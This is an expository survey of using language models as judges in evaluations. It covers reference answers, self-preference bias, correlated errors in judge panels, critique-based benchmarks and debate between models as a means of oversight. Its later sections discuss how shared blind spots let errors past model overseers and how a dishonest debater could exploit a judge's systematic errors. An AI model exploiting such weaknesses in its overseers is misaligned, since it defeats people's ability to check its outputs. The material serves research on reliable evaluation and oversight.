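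The reference must be correct, but it doesn't have to be written by a person. On questions GPT-4o could answer, its answers worked about as well as human-written references once people had confirmed them. Deliberately wrong references lowered agreement to 0.21, compared with 0.46 without a reference. The judges occasionally detected a wrong reference and overrode it.

Wrong references are not rare. MT-Bench, the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, uses GPT-4's solutions as references for mathematics and reasoning problems. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 solutions were wrong or inconsistent. One problem was to find the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). GPT-4 dropped a minus sign, got an area of 0 and concluded that the three points lie on a line. The correct area is 3.

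The judges in this study date from 2024, and current models could answer many more of the questions. However, developers test new models on questions that are hard for existing models, and a judge most needs help with those questions.

Reference answers can make a judge perform worse when a task has many good answers. Kumar and colleagues had a judge look for factual errors in news summaries. It scored 0.769 with the original article but only 0.618 when it also had a correct reference summary, apparently because it treated true statements as errors if the reference summary omitted them. On questions with a single right answer, the judge scored higher with the reference answer (0.919) than with the supporting facts (0.852).

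A rubric lists what a good answer should contain, so it can guide the judge without presenting one answer as the only correct one. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of professional finance tasks, giving a judge the rubric raised the correlation between its scores and those of human experts from 0.204 to 0.627. The person who writes the rubric decides what counts, so any omission will affect every score.

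### Preferring its own answers

Krumdick and colleagues also found that judge models accepted wrong answers more often when they had written those answers themselves. The gap was especially large when the judge had no reference answer or used one it had written. This *self-preference* is separate from the advantage a model gains by writing the test.

A judge that often picks its own answers may simply have written better ones. Suppose a judge and a rival model answer 100 questions. On 30 of them only the judge's answer is right, on 10 only the rival's is, and on the rest the two answers are equally good. A perfect judge would correctly prefer its own answer in 30 of the 40 unequal pairs, or 75%.

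A judge's unfair preference for its own answers can show up in the 10 pairs where only the rival is right. If the judge picks its own wrong answer in seven of them, it may be repeating the mistake it made when answering rather than favoring its own work. One test is to replace its answers with wrong answers from another model of similar ability. If the judge picks those just as often, authorship doesn't explain its errors.

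*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) makes such a comparison with 11 models. On a mathematics test, the measured self-preference of Qwen2.5-72B fell from 54.1% to 20.0%, and five models no longer showed any. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, most models still had a significant preference for their own answers. So the judge's ignorance of the correct answer explains much, but not all, of what earlier studies counted as self-preference. Replacing the judge may remove a preference for its own work, but it will help with ignorance only if the new judge knows the answer.

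Open-ended questions have no wrong answers to count. For these, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared answers of roughly equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, in both orders. Its bias was

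β = ρ − ρ₀,

where ρ is the share of pairs in which it chose its own answer both times, and ρ₀ is the share in which it chose a designated answer both times when two other models had written the pair.

LongCat-Flash-Chat, the most biased model, chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, so its β was 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was at the other extreme, favouring other models' answers with a β of −0.229. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of other models and three were close to neutral.

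A developer can't assume that a capable judge is unbiased. Thirteen of the models could pick the clearly better of two answers at least 80% of the time. Of these, six favoured their own answers by more than 0.08, four favoured others' by more than 0.08 and three fell in between.

The exact figures are less reliable, because "equal quality" was judged by two models, GPT-5 and Gemini, whose scores correlated at only 0.66. If both undervalued some strength in DeepSeek's answers, DeepSeek would be right to prefer those answers but would look biased. As an outside check, three human experts grouped answers of similar quality. Their groupings matched the models' classification of pairs as equal or unequal in 79.8% of deliberately difficult cases.

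The baseline, as Yang and colleagues define it, can't remove general preferences for a style or length, although they also say that it does. It includes each pair of other models in both directions, so every consistent choice counts once for the designated answer and once against it. ρ₀ is therefore half the judge's rate of consistent choices, whatever style the judge favors. A judge that favors long answers and writes long answers would get a high β even without any special preference for its own work.

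A preference for familiar text could produce the same pattern. *Perplexity* measures how surprising a text is to a model. If the model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

The higher the probabilities a model assigns to a text's tokens, the lower the text's perplexity. If every token has a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, and if every token has a probability of one tenth, it is 10. Models tend to assign low perplexity to their own text because they wrote it by choosing likely tokens. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) suggest in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* that judges in effect treat low perplexity as quality.

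On this explanation, a judge can favour its own answers without recognising them, so hiding which model wrote each answer should make little difference. It should also favour related models, which write in a similar way. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a medical study, supports both predictions. All eight judges ranked their own answers more favourably than outside judges did. Revealing the models' names reduced the bias by only about 8%, and the judges favoured answers from their own model family about as much as they favoured their own. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested judges that handle images as well as text, found signs of family preference in nine of 12 pairings of Qwen-based models.

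Familiarity remains an unproven explanation. Related models may also prefer the same answers because they share beliefs about medicine. And if models generally find their own text familiar, familiarity alone cannot explain why nine of the 20 models in the study by Yang and colleagues favoured other models' answers. A better test would reword answers to make them more or less familiar to the judge without changing their content.

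Changing the prompt helps somewhat. Yang and colleagues had four strongly biased judges choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. This reduced their bias by 31.5% on average. Asking a judge to explain its reasoning first was less effective and sometimes increased the bias slightly.

### One model that ranks and assesses documents

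Models tend to favor their own output, but a pipeline can also guarantee a model a good mark. A clear example comes from information retrieval, the study of search engines, where researchers compare systems by how high they rank the relevant documents. People used to decide which documents were relevant, but models now do much of this work. The same kind of model can also improve a search system by reordering its results.

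The usual measure, NDCG, gives each document credit for its relevance, with less credit further down the list:

DCG = Σ relᵢ / log₂(i + 1),

where relᵢ is the relevance of the document in position i. Dividing by the DCG of the best possible order gives a score between 0 and 1. Now suppose that a system sorts documents by a model's relevance scores and that the evaluation uses those same scores as the truth. The list is then in the best possible order by definition. It would get full marks even if the scores were random, provided that the ranking and the evaluation used the same ones. The mark can fall below 1 only if the evaluation counts relevant documents that the system never retrieved.

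Dietz and colleagues demonstrated the problem with systems from a 2024 task at TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. They used Umbrela, a model-based relevance assessor, to reorder each system's results. The reordered results scored higher on human assessors' labels, so Umbrela's scores did contain useful information. But when Umbrela was also used to evaluate the results, twelve systems scored above 0.95, compared with only 0.68 to 0.72 on the human assessors' labels.

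Umbrela and the human assessors also disagreed about which of two reordered systems was better in 18% of cases, more than twice the rate for the original systems. A judge can therefore work reasonably well until developers build it into the product it is judging. Umbrela's own ability also limits the test, because a new system would get no credit for finding a relevant document that Umbrela had overlooked.

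Dietz and colleagues recommend using one model for ranking and an unrelated one for assessment. This prevents the ranking model from automatically getting full marks, but unrelated models may still share training text and mistakes. A team can also accidentally fit its system to the assessor, for example by training it on data that reflect the assessor's preferences.

### What high agreement can hide

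Model judges often agree well with people when given a correct reference and a task with a clear answer. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge compared legal answers with official ones and reached the same verdict as human raters 88.3% of the time. In *No Free Labels*, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 also agreed closely with analysts about which of two responses was correct when given human-written references.

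Agreement is lower on some other tasks. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that a model's marks on a Polish legal qualifying exam differed substantially from those of the expert committee. Bavaresco (2025) calls the evidence from earlier studies of model judges mixed.

A judge's errors may all lean the same way even when its average agreement with people is high. In *Beyond Case Law*, people accepted 72.0% of the answers and the judge only 62.1%. The judge rejected 15% of the answers that people had accepted but accepted only 3% of those they had rejected, partly because it penalised correct answers that lacked detail. It would therefore underrate a system that gives brief, correct answers. A developer can correct the overall score statistically with a sample of human labels, but comparisons between systems remain unfair if some write more briefly than others.

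How agreement is measured can also hide differences between judges. *Climate Finance Bench* (2025) compared judges with a human annotator on 330 answers. On a measure that gave credit for partial matches, Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 83.9%. On a strict measure, Llama scored 54.2% and Claude 68.7%.

Even a judge that ranks systems perfectly can be unreliable on single answers. Dietz and colleagues cite a study of conversational systems in which automatic measures ranked the systems in exactly the same order as people did, although the measures' agreement with people on individual labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.61. Errors on single answers can cancel out over a whole test. The measures were good enough to rank those systems, but a developer who uses verdicts to decide which answers to correct needs each verdict to be right.

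A judge's average accuracy can hide a blind spot that it shares with a model it judges. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and the judge grades 98% of 900 correctly but only half of the other 100, which fall in its blind spot. Its overall accuracy is 93.2%. If two new models both answer the 900 correctly, only the other 100 can separate them, and on those the judge is no better than chance. If it shares one model's errors on those questions, it will do worse than chance and will favour that model.

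Dietz and colleagues warn that researchers often validate judges on older systems, although evaluations are meant to identify the best new ones. Older systems may differ mostly on questions that the judge understands. Krumdick and colleagues used a more revealing check, in which the judge answers each question itself and people then check its verdicts separately on the questions it got wrong. This check requires correct answers to hard questions, and each question in their finance benchmark took about an hour to create.

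## Panels of judges that share errors

An obvious remedy for one judge's blind spots is to ask several judges and take the majority verdict. A theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 makes this look very promising. Suppose that k judges, an odd number, each answer a yes/no question correctly with probability p, independently of one another. The probability that the majority is right is

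Σ C(k, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = (k + 1)/2 to k,

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i judges out of k. If p is above one half, this probability rises as the panel grows and approaches 1. When each judge is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three judges, 90% with nine and 98% with 25.

The theorem assumes that the judges do better than chance and that their errors are independent. Model judges usually meet the first condition but not the second. Their errors can coincide even if they never see one another's verdicts. Suppose 80% of the questions in a test are easy, and each judge gets 95% of them right. The other 20% contain a trap, and each judge gets only 30% of those right. The judges err independently on any one question, but their errors cluster on the trap questions.

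| Number of judges | Majority right, errors clustered | Majority right, errors independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| 3 | 83.7% | 91.4% |
| 9 | 82.0% | 98.8% |
| Very many | 80.0% | 100% |

As the panel grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right on the easy questions and wrong on the trap questions. Nine judges therefore do no better than one, and a very large panel does worse.

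*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) also found that 15 small models making rough numerical estimates tended to err in the same direction on the same questions. The correlation between different models' average errors was about 0.65, and mistakes in the answer key explained little of it. Repeated answers from a single model varied independently around its average answer to each question.

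### The effective number of judges

To measure the overlap, record a 1 for each item that a judge gets wrong and a 0 for each item it gets right. The correlation between two judges' records, φ, is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they err on exactly the same items. If each record has variance σ², the average of k independent records has variance σ²/k. If every pair has correlation φ, the variance of the average is σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. The *effective number of judges* is the number of independent judges whose average would have that same variance:

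k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The formula comes from the statistician Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey samples. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied it to nine models whose errors had an average φ of 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18 effective votes.

Adding more judges of the same kind barely helps. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by k gives 1 / (1/k + (1 − 1/k)φ), which approaches 1/φ as k grows. With φ at 0.391, the limit is about 2.6 votes. Five such judges are worth 1.95 votes, and a hundred are worth 2.52. The two judges in the earlier example, where one repeated half of the other's errors, are worth 1.4 votes.

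The effective number of votes measures how much a panel's errors average out, not how accurate the panel is. A panel of excellent judges with two effective votes may be more accurate than a panel of poor judges with five.

### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, MNLI, they decided whether one sentence implied a second, contradicted it or did neither. SNLI is a similar test, and in AlphaNLI the judges chose the more plausible of two explanations. These three datasets each supplied 1,000 items with labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct. In a fourth test, RewardBench, the judges picked the better of two answers.

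To estimate what independent judges would achieve, Kohli simulated nine judges with the same error patterns as the real ones but with independent votes.

| Test | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best member | Prediction for independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

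On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, there would have been fewer than one such item. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same quality.

More complex ways of combining the votes helped little. One method estimated each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes, and another gave more weight to judges that had been accurate on items with known answers. These two methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the prediction. A third method, which used the correlations to set the weights, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI.

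The 22-point gap on MNLI probably overstates what more independent models could gain. The simulation accounted for disagreement among people only by sorting the items into three groups, and it treated all items within a group as equally hard. The trap questions show how much a minority of hard items can matter. Many MNLI items are also ambiguous. Of the 51 that every judge got wrong, 36 were in the third of the items on which people disagreed most. It is debatable whether a judge that sides with a large minority of people has made an error.

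People's errors overlap too. Kohli estimated that ten human labels are worth only 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. The labels were drawn at random from the 100 for each item, so the overlap reflects only how ambiguous the items are. The estimate implies a φ of 0.08 to 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the models. Ambiguity could therefore account for very roughly a fifth to a half of the models' overlap, but the rest needs another explanation. Even on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.67 votes.

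Newer models give much the same result. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, gave items from the same three datasets to 32 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and found that the panel was worth 1.97 to 2.23 votes. When the aim was instead to reproduce the spread of human opinion on each item, the panel did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people.

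### How alike the mistakes are

When judges fail on the same question but give different wrong answers, a majority may still be right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

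Random choice is a weak baseline for measuring agreement on wrong answers, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because it looked attractive. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%.

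Some pairs of models share more wrong answers than others, which tempting options don't explain. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer agreed more often on wrong answers, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. Accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different developers. Models from different developers may therefore not be independent. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

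More accurate models make fewer errors, so a panel of them isn't necessarily worse, but the errors that remain are harder for other models to catch. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, less accurate models scored too high because they shared some of its errors, and more accurate models scored too low.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied the same problem with a measure of similarity that adjusts for accuracy, since two good models often agree just because both are usually right. The measure has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies as the pair being compared. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each option.

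Nine judges marked answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct, and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, however, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. A judge may therefore still favour another company's model if the two make the same mistakes.

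Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Harder questions explained little of this trend. The evidence is a correlation among models from early 2025 or before, so it doesn't establish the cause or show that the trend will continue. If the trend does continue, models' mistakes will become more alike just as people find them harder to spot and rely more on other models to catch them.

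Different kinds of judges can make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. The study compared 84 of Jev's most confident errors, on essays, dialogues and other texts that people had rated, with the verdicts of three ordinary language models on the same items. Of the 252 verdicts, 96.0% repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, about 50.3% would have done so, after accounting for each judge's general tendency to give that answer. For a second model of this kind, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

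The median verdict of several judges was never significantly more accurate than the verdict of the most accurate judge. However, the raters had disagreed with each other on most of Jev's confident errors that had several ratings. All the judges also worked from the same written criteria, which may have left out conventions that the raters followed. If so, the judges would share an error for the same reason that programs written from one faulty specification do. The difference in design may also be smaller than it looks, because the Decider is a retrained language model and Jev's training data are undisclosed.

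### When a panel is worth having

*Replacing Judges with Juries*, by Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), makes the best-known case for panels. They pooled the verdicts of three small models, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, and compared the result with GPT-4. The first three rows below show agreement with human judgments, measured by Cohen's kappa, on questions where the judges had a reference answer. The last row shows how well the judges' ranking of chatbots correlated with one based on public votes.

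| Test | Panel of three | Its best member | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.763 | 0.749 | 0.627 |
| TriviaQA | 0.906 | 0.902 | 0.841 |
| HotpotQA | 0.867 | 0.873 | 0.830 |
| Chatbot ranking | 0.917 | 0.883 | 0.817 |

The panel cost less than a seventh as much as GPT-4 and reduced the favouritism of individual judges. In one test, the judge that overrated a model the most was the model itself. The panel's deviations from human scores varied less from model to model than any single judge's.

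Kohli reconciles these results with the nine-judge study by saying that Verga and colleagues compared their panel with the average judge, which a panel naturally beats. Kohli's own panel did so on MNLI, scoring 72.0% against the nine judges' average of 67.5%. But in the table above, the panel also beat its best member on three of four tests, mostly by small margins. So a panel can usually be expected to beat its average member, but not its best one. It is least likely to beat its best member when that judge is much better than the rest, as on SNLI, because the others outvote it on items that it alone gets right.

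The comparison with the best member is also somewhat unfair to panels, because a developer needs items with known answers to find out which judge is best. Haiku was the best of the three on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, but Command R was best on TriviaQA. A panel is a reasonable choice for a developer without items that have known answers, which are needed to measure each judge's accuracy and φ.

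A large panel at Amazon did beat every one of its members. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) had seven models, each with three different prompts, check whether product descriptions supported statements such as "the colour is silver". The 21 judges had an average φ of 0.36 and were worth about 2.6 independent votes, but their majority verdict matched the final labels 95.0% of the time. That figure is partly circular because the researchers accepted a label without human review when the majority agreed with what the data generator had intended, which happened for 89% of products.

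An audit of 400 of those accepted labels provides better evidence. A human expert overturned 12 of the 300 on which the judges disagreed and none of the 100 on which they were unanimous. The true error rate for unanimous verdicts could still be as high as about 3%, but that is well below Kohli's 9.1%. However, the task was more clear-cut than ambiguous language inference, and the unanimous verdicts also matched the intended label. The value of unanimity therefore has to be measured for each task.

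### What might make judges err differently

Reducing φ from 0.39 to 0.20 would make nine judges worth 3.5 independent votes instead of 2.2. The easiest methods don't come close to that improvement. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) sampled the same judge several times and found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. On one test, the smallest Qwen3 model scored 46.3% with one vote and 48.2% with five. In Kohli's study, rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness all left the nine judges at about 2.2 votes. Asking them to reason step by step before answering raised φ to 0.456.

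Choosing models from different developers helps a little. In the Amazon study, three model families with one prompt each scored 91.8%, and one family with three prompts scored 89.9%. But in Kohli's study, φ averaged 0.39 between families, only slightly below the roughly 0.44 within them. The most similar pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. Using only the best judge from each of the seven families gave 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the full panel.

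Choosing judges by their measured errors may be better. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 judges and replaced up to two with weaker models that erred differently. This raised a related measure of diversity by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. They picked and tested the panels on the same items, so the gains on new items would probably be smaller. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), a rule that learned how to combine 15 models also gave more weight to those with unusual errors, and the models' individual accuracy hardly mattered.

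Developers could also train judges to differ from one another. *The Best Second Opinion Is Right Where the Primary Is Wrong* (2026) cites earlier research in which models with more different training made less correlated errors. It also cites a 2003 study that found only a weak link between measures of diversity and the accuracy of real groups of classifiers. Diversity is useful only if some judges are right where the others are wrong. A lower φ doesn't establish this, because a judge that errs at random would also lower it.

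The strongest results come from giving the judges outside evidence. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) changed a number or a name in factual claims and asked three small models to judge them. Without a reference text, the correlation between the judges' errors (φ) was about 0.39, and all three accepted 15.9% of the claims with a wrong number and 3.1% of those with a wrong name. With a trusted reference, no false claim got past all three judges and φ fell to about zero, mostly because the judges made almost no errors and there was little left to correlate.

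Those claims directly contradicted their references, which made the errors easy to find. On 190 false scientific claims, the number that all three judges accepted fell from 10 to 0 when the judges could read the abstract of the relevant paper, though φ remained at 0.11. A panel of three larger models without references did worse, unanimously accepting 21 of the same claims.

Even imperfect references can help judges reject false claims. Zhou and Lin tried a simple keyword search that found relevant evidence for fewer than half of the false claims. When the judges had to confirm each accepted claim against the search results, the share of false claims they accepted still fell from 21% to about 2%. However, the share of true claims they accepted also fell, from 60% to about 30%. References can also distract judges from errors within a claim. On claims that contradicted themselves, the majority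 accepted about 1% without a reference and 14% with one.

Many pipelines use outside evidence only when the judges disagree. Zhou and Lin found that, for the claims with altered numbers, checking every disputed claim against a reference cut the share of false claims accepted from 43% to 20%. The judges had unanimously accepted all of the remaining 20%, so a pipeline that checks only disputed claims would miss them.

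## Models that search for errors in each other's answers

Judges that share a mistake can all return the same wrong verdict, and a verdict alone contains no evidence to check. A developer can instead ask a model to point to a specific error. For example, few people can tell at a glance whether 8,051 is prime, but if one model claims that it is and another replies that 83 × 97 = 8,051, anyone who can multiply can confirm that the claim is false. The equation is a *witness*, a small piece of evidence that proves a particular error and that people can check without redoing the rest of the work.

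The best argument for letting models run most of an evaluation is that they can produce witnesses, which are pieces of evidence that prove an answer wrong and can be checked independently. Finding one fault is often easier than producing a faultless answer, and checking the fault is easier still. For example, if an answer says a number is prime and a model finds two smaller factors, somebody can confirm the error by multiplying them, regardless of which model found them or how reliable it usually is.

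A critic can't show that some answers are wrong because it doesn't have access to the evidence. For example, only the new donanemab label shows that the old dose is outdated, so a critic that can't look up the label can't prove the error. Failing to find evidence of an error therefore doesn't prove that an answer is right.

### Critique-Resilient Benchmarking

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, built an entire mathematics benchmark on this idea. They were preparing for a time when people can no longer write questions hard enough for the best models or verify the answers. In their method, Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, an answer counts as correct if no critic has convincingly proved it wrong. It works as follows:

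1. A model writes a question in one of 44 areas of mathematics and answers it.
2. The other models look for flaws in the question and errors in its author's answer. A single upheld objection removes the question, and the author may try again, up to five attempts in all.
3. Every other model answers each surviving question.
4. The question's author accepts each answer or submits a critique with a witness, such as a counterexample or an invalid step. A critique can also claim that an answer is too obscure to verify, if it identifies the gap.
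5. The critic and the answering model may debate the claim for up to five turns each, and then the models not involved vote on it. A unanimous verdict stands. If the vote is split, a person with a master's or doctoral degree in mathematics or computer science decides.

In one example from the paper, about operators on an infinite-dimensional space, the answer called the Hilbert–Schmidt norm the trace norm. The critic pointed this out and the answering model conceded. Five of the six judges upheld the critique, but GPT-3.5 voted for the answering model, even though its explanation supported the critique. The case therefore went to a person, who had to know the definitions of the two norms but did not have to check the rest of the answer.

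The outcomes feed into a ranking model:

Pr(answer survives) = σ(β − α − δ), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. β is the strength of the model that answers, α is the strength of the question's author, and δ is how much harder this question is than the author's others. If β is 2 and α and δ are both 0.5, then β − α − δ is 1 and the answer survives 73% of the time. If the author is one unit stronger, it survives 50% of the time. Only differences affect the result, so the researchers fix the scale by making the β values add up to zero.

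α combines two skills, writing hard questions and spotting errors. Marro and colleagues wanted to separate them but found that the outcomes don't allow it. When an answer survives, the question may have been easy or the critic may have missed an error, and the record looks the same in both cases.

### What the ranking shows

The eight models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 areas, and 271 of the 352 questions were valid. The four strongest models wrote a valid question in every area, while GPT-3.5 did so in only 8. Seven models answered each valid question, giving 1,897 outcomes.

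| What happened | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| The model gave no answer | 78 |
| The question's author accepted the answer | 1,201 |
| Judges unanimously upheld a critique | 566 |
| Judges unanimously rejected a critique | 10 |
| A person decided | 44 |

The published counts add up to two more than the total. Human adjudication took about 90 hours, and running the models cost about $3,300.

Although models wrote all of the benchmark's questions and answers, its ranking of the answering models agreed well with their results on three mathematics contests written by people, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85. Scores from part of the questions also correctly predicted 92% of the outcomes on the rest, compared with 65% for always guessing that the answer survives.

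However, the correlations are high partly because the eight models fall into two groups of very different ability. On the 2025 AIME contest, four scored 89% or more and the other four 20% or less. A ranking that put the strong group first and ordered the models within each group at random would have an average correlation of 0.76. The contests therefore confirm that the method can tell strong models from weak ones, but they provide much less evidence about whether it can rank close rivals, and little about whether any particular answer is correct.

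Most of the answers got very little scrutiny. The 1,201 accepted answers had passed only one critic, the model that wrote the question, and no judge saw them. For questions written by GPT-3.5, that critic was GPT-3.5. No person reviewed the 566 critiques that the judges upheld unanimously. The judges were also instructed to treat a concession by the answering model as confirmation that the critic was right, so a model that conceded too easily could lose even if its answer was correct.

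Suppose all eight models believe the same false lemma, and one of them writes a question that depends on it. That model's own answer stands because no other model objects. If another model answers correctly, the question's author submits a critique based on the lemma, and the judges unanimously uphold the critique. The correct answer is marked wrong, as it would be with a wrong answer key, and no person sees the case.

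Marro and colleagues also had each of the eight models adjudicate in place of people. Even with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o as the adjudicator, the ranking had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the original. The researchers take this as a sign that people could adjudicate between models much more capable than themselves. This is weak evidence, because people had decided only 44 of the outcomes, too few to change the ranking much. It is more encouraging that the weak models also agreed with people on most of the individual claims.

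A further analysis treated the verdicts of GPT-5.4, a stronger model, as correct. By that standard, the eight models answered between 16% and 99% of the questions correctly, but 88% to 96% of their critiques were right. GPT-3.5 was right on 16% of its answers and 95% of its critiques. Marro and colleagues conclude that catching errors is substantially easier than avoiding them.

Their figures probably support a narrower claim. The reported F1 score should fall when a critic misses errors, but for every model it almost exactly equals 2a / (1 + a), where a is the share of critiques that GPT-5.4 agreed with. F1 takes that value when no correctly accepted answers are counted, which suggests that the analysis covered only critiques that alleged an error. If so, the 95% means that GPT-3.5 was usually right when it alleged an error, and a critic that found one error in ten could score as well as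 one that found them all. The standard for these scores, GPT-5.4, is also a model, from the company that made three of the eight models tested.

Among 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same question, GPT-5.4 judged 160 pairs (4.2%) to be incompatible, so at least one answer in each was wrong. The rate was 14% to 18% in pairs that included GPT-3.5, but at most 0.4% among the four strongest models. Marro and colleagues infer that fewer wrong answers survive as models improve. That is plausible, but two strong models that make the same mistake also give compatible answers.

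### Debate between models

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that models argue in front of a weaker judge. Suppose two debaters disagree about the sum of 1,000 numbers, a list too long for the judge to add up. Each must state a subtotal for each half of the list. Since their totals differ, they disagree about at least one half, and the debate moves there. After ten steps they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can look up.

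*The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises a theorem from the proposal, which is that debate with optimal play can answer any question in PSPACE even if the judge is limited to polynomial-time computation. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, including many that would take impractically long. Debate can therefore let the judge settle questions far harder than any it could work out alone.

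The theorem assumes that the debaters play perfectly and that the judge gets the final small claim right. Later theoretical work deals with cases where these assumptions fail, such as arguments that are persuasive but too complicated for the judge to evaluate, or systematic errors by the judge that a dishonest debater can exploit. Debate also works only when the debaters disagree. If both misread the same number in the list in the same way, they will state the same wrong total and the judge will have no disputed number to look up.

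Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) note in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that debate helped in earlier studies when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but not consistently when everyone had the same information. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the debaters giving the judge evidence.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming problems and visual logic puzzles that the judge could see in full. A strong model wrote a solution, the same model acting as critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The researchers checked the verdicts against test programs and the puzzles' hidden solutions. They compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the strong model argues for its solution without a critic.

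Debate clearly improved the verdicts in three of five pairings of strong and weak models. The judges' F1 score, averaged over correct and incorrect solutions, rose by 7 to 16 points, and they accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. The critic gave them something concrete to check, such as an input on which the program failed. A single critique worked as well as a full debate with rebuttals. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant did not help the judges as much as debate did.

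In the other two pairings, debate made no difference. The critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked less for itself. The share of gpt-oss-20B's correct verdicts in which it did its own checking fell from 67–82% under consultancy to 16–31% when there was a critic. A critic doesn't help if the judge only summarises what it said. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

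Their study also gives better evidence that checking is easier than solving. The strong models solved 60% to 74% of the problems but judged 76% to 91% of solutions correctly. A checker that approved every solution would be right 60% to 74% of the time, so only accuracy above that baseline reflects an ability to find errors. Since the same model was both solver and critic, a model can evidently find some of its own mistakes in a finished solution.

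Carro and colleagues compared model judges with people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated true and false statements about little-known technologies, such as mirror life, and 507 people served as judges across the experiments. After the debate, the accuracy of individual human judges rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is only modestly better than chance. Listening to a single consultant didn't improve their accuracy at all. The starting figure was below 50% partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of the judges to hold a false belief about the topic.

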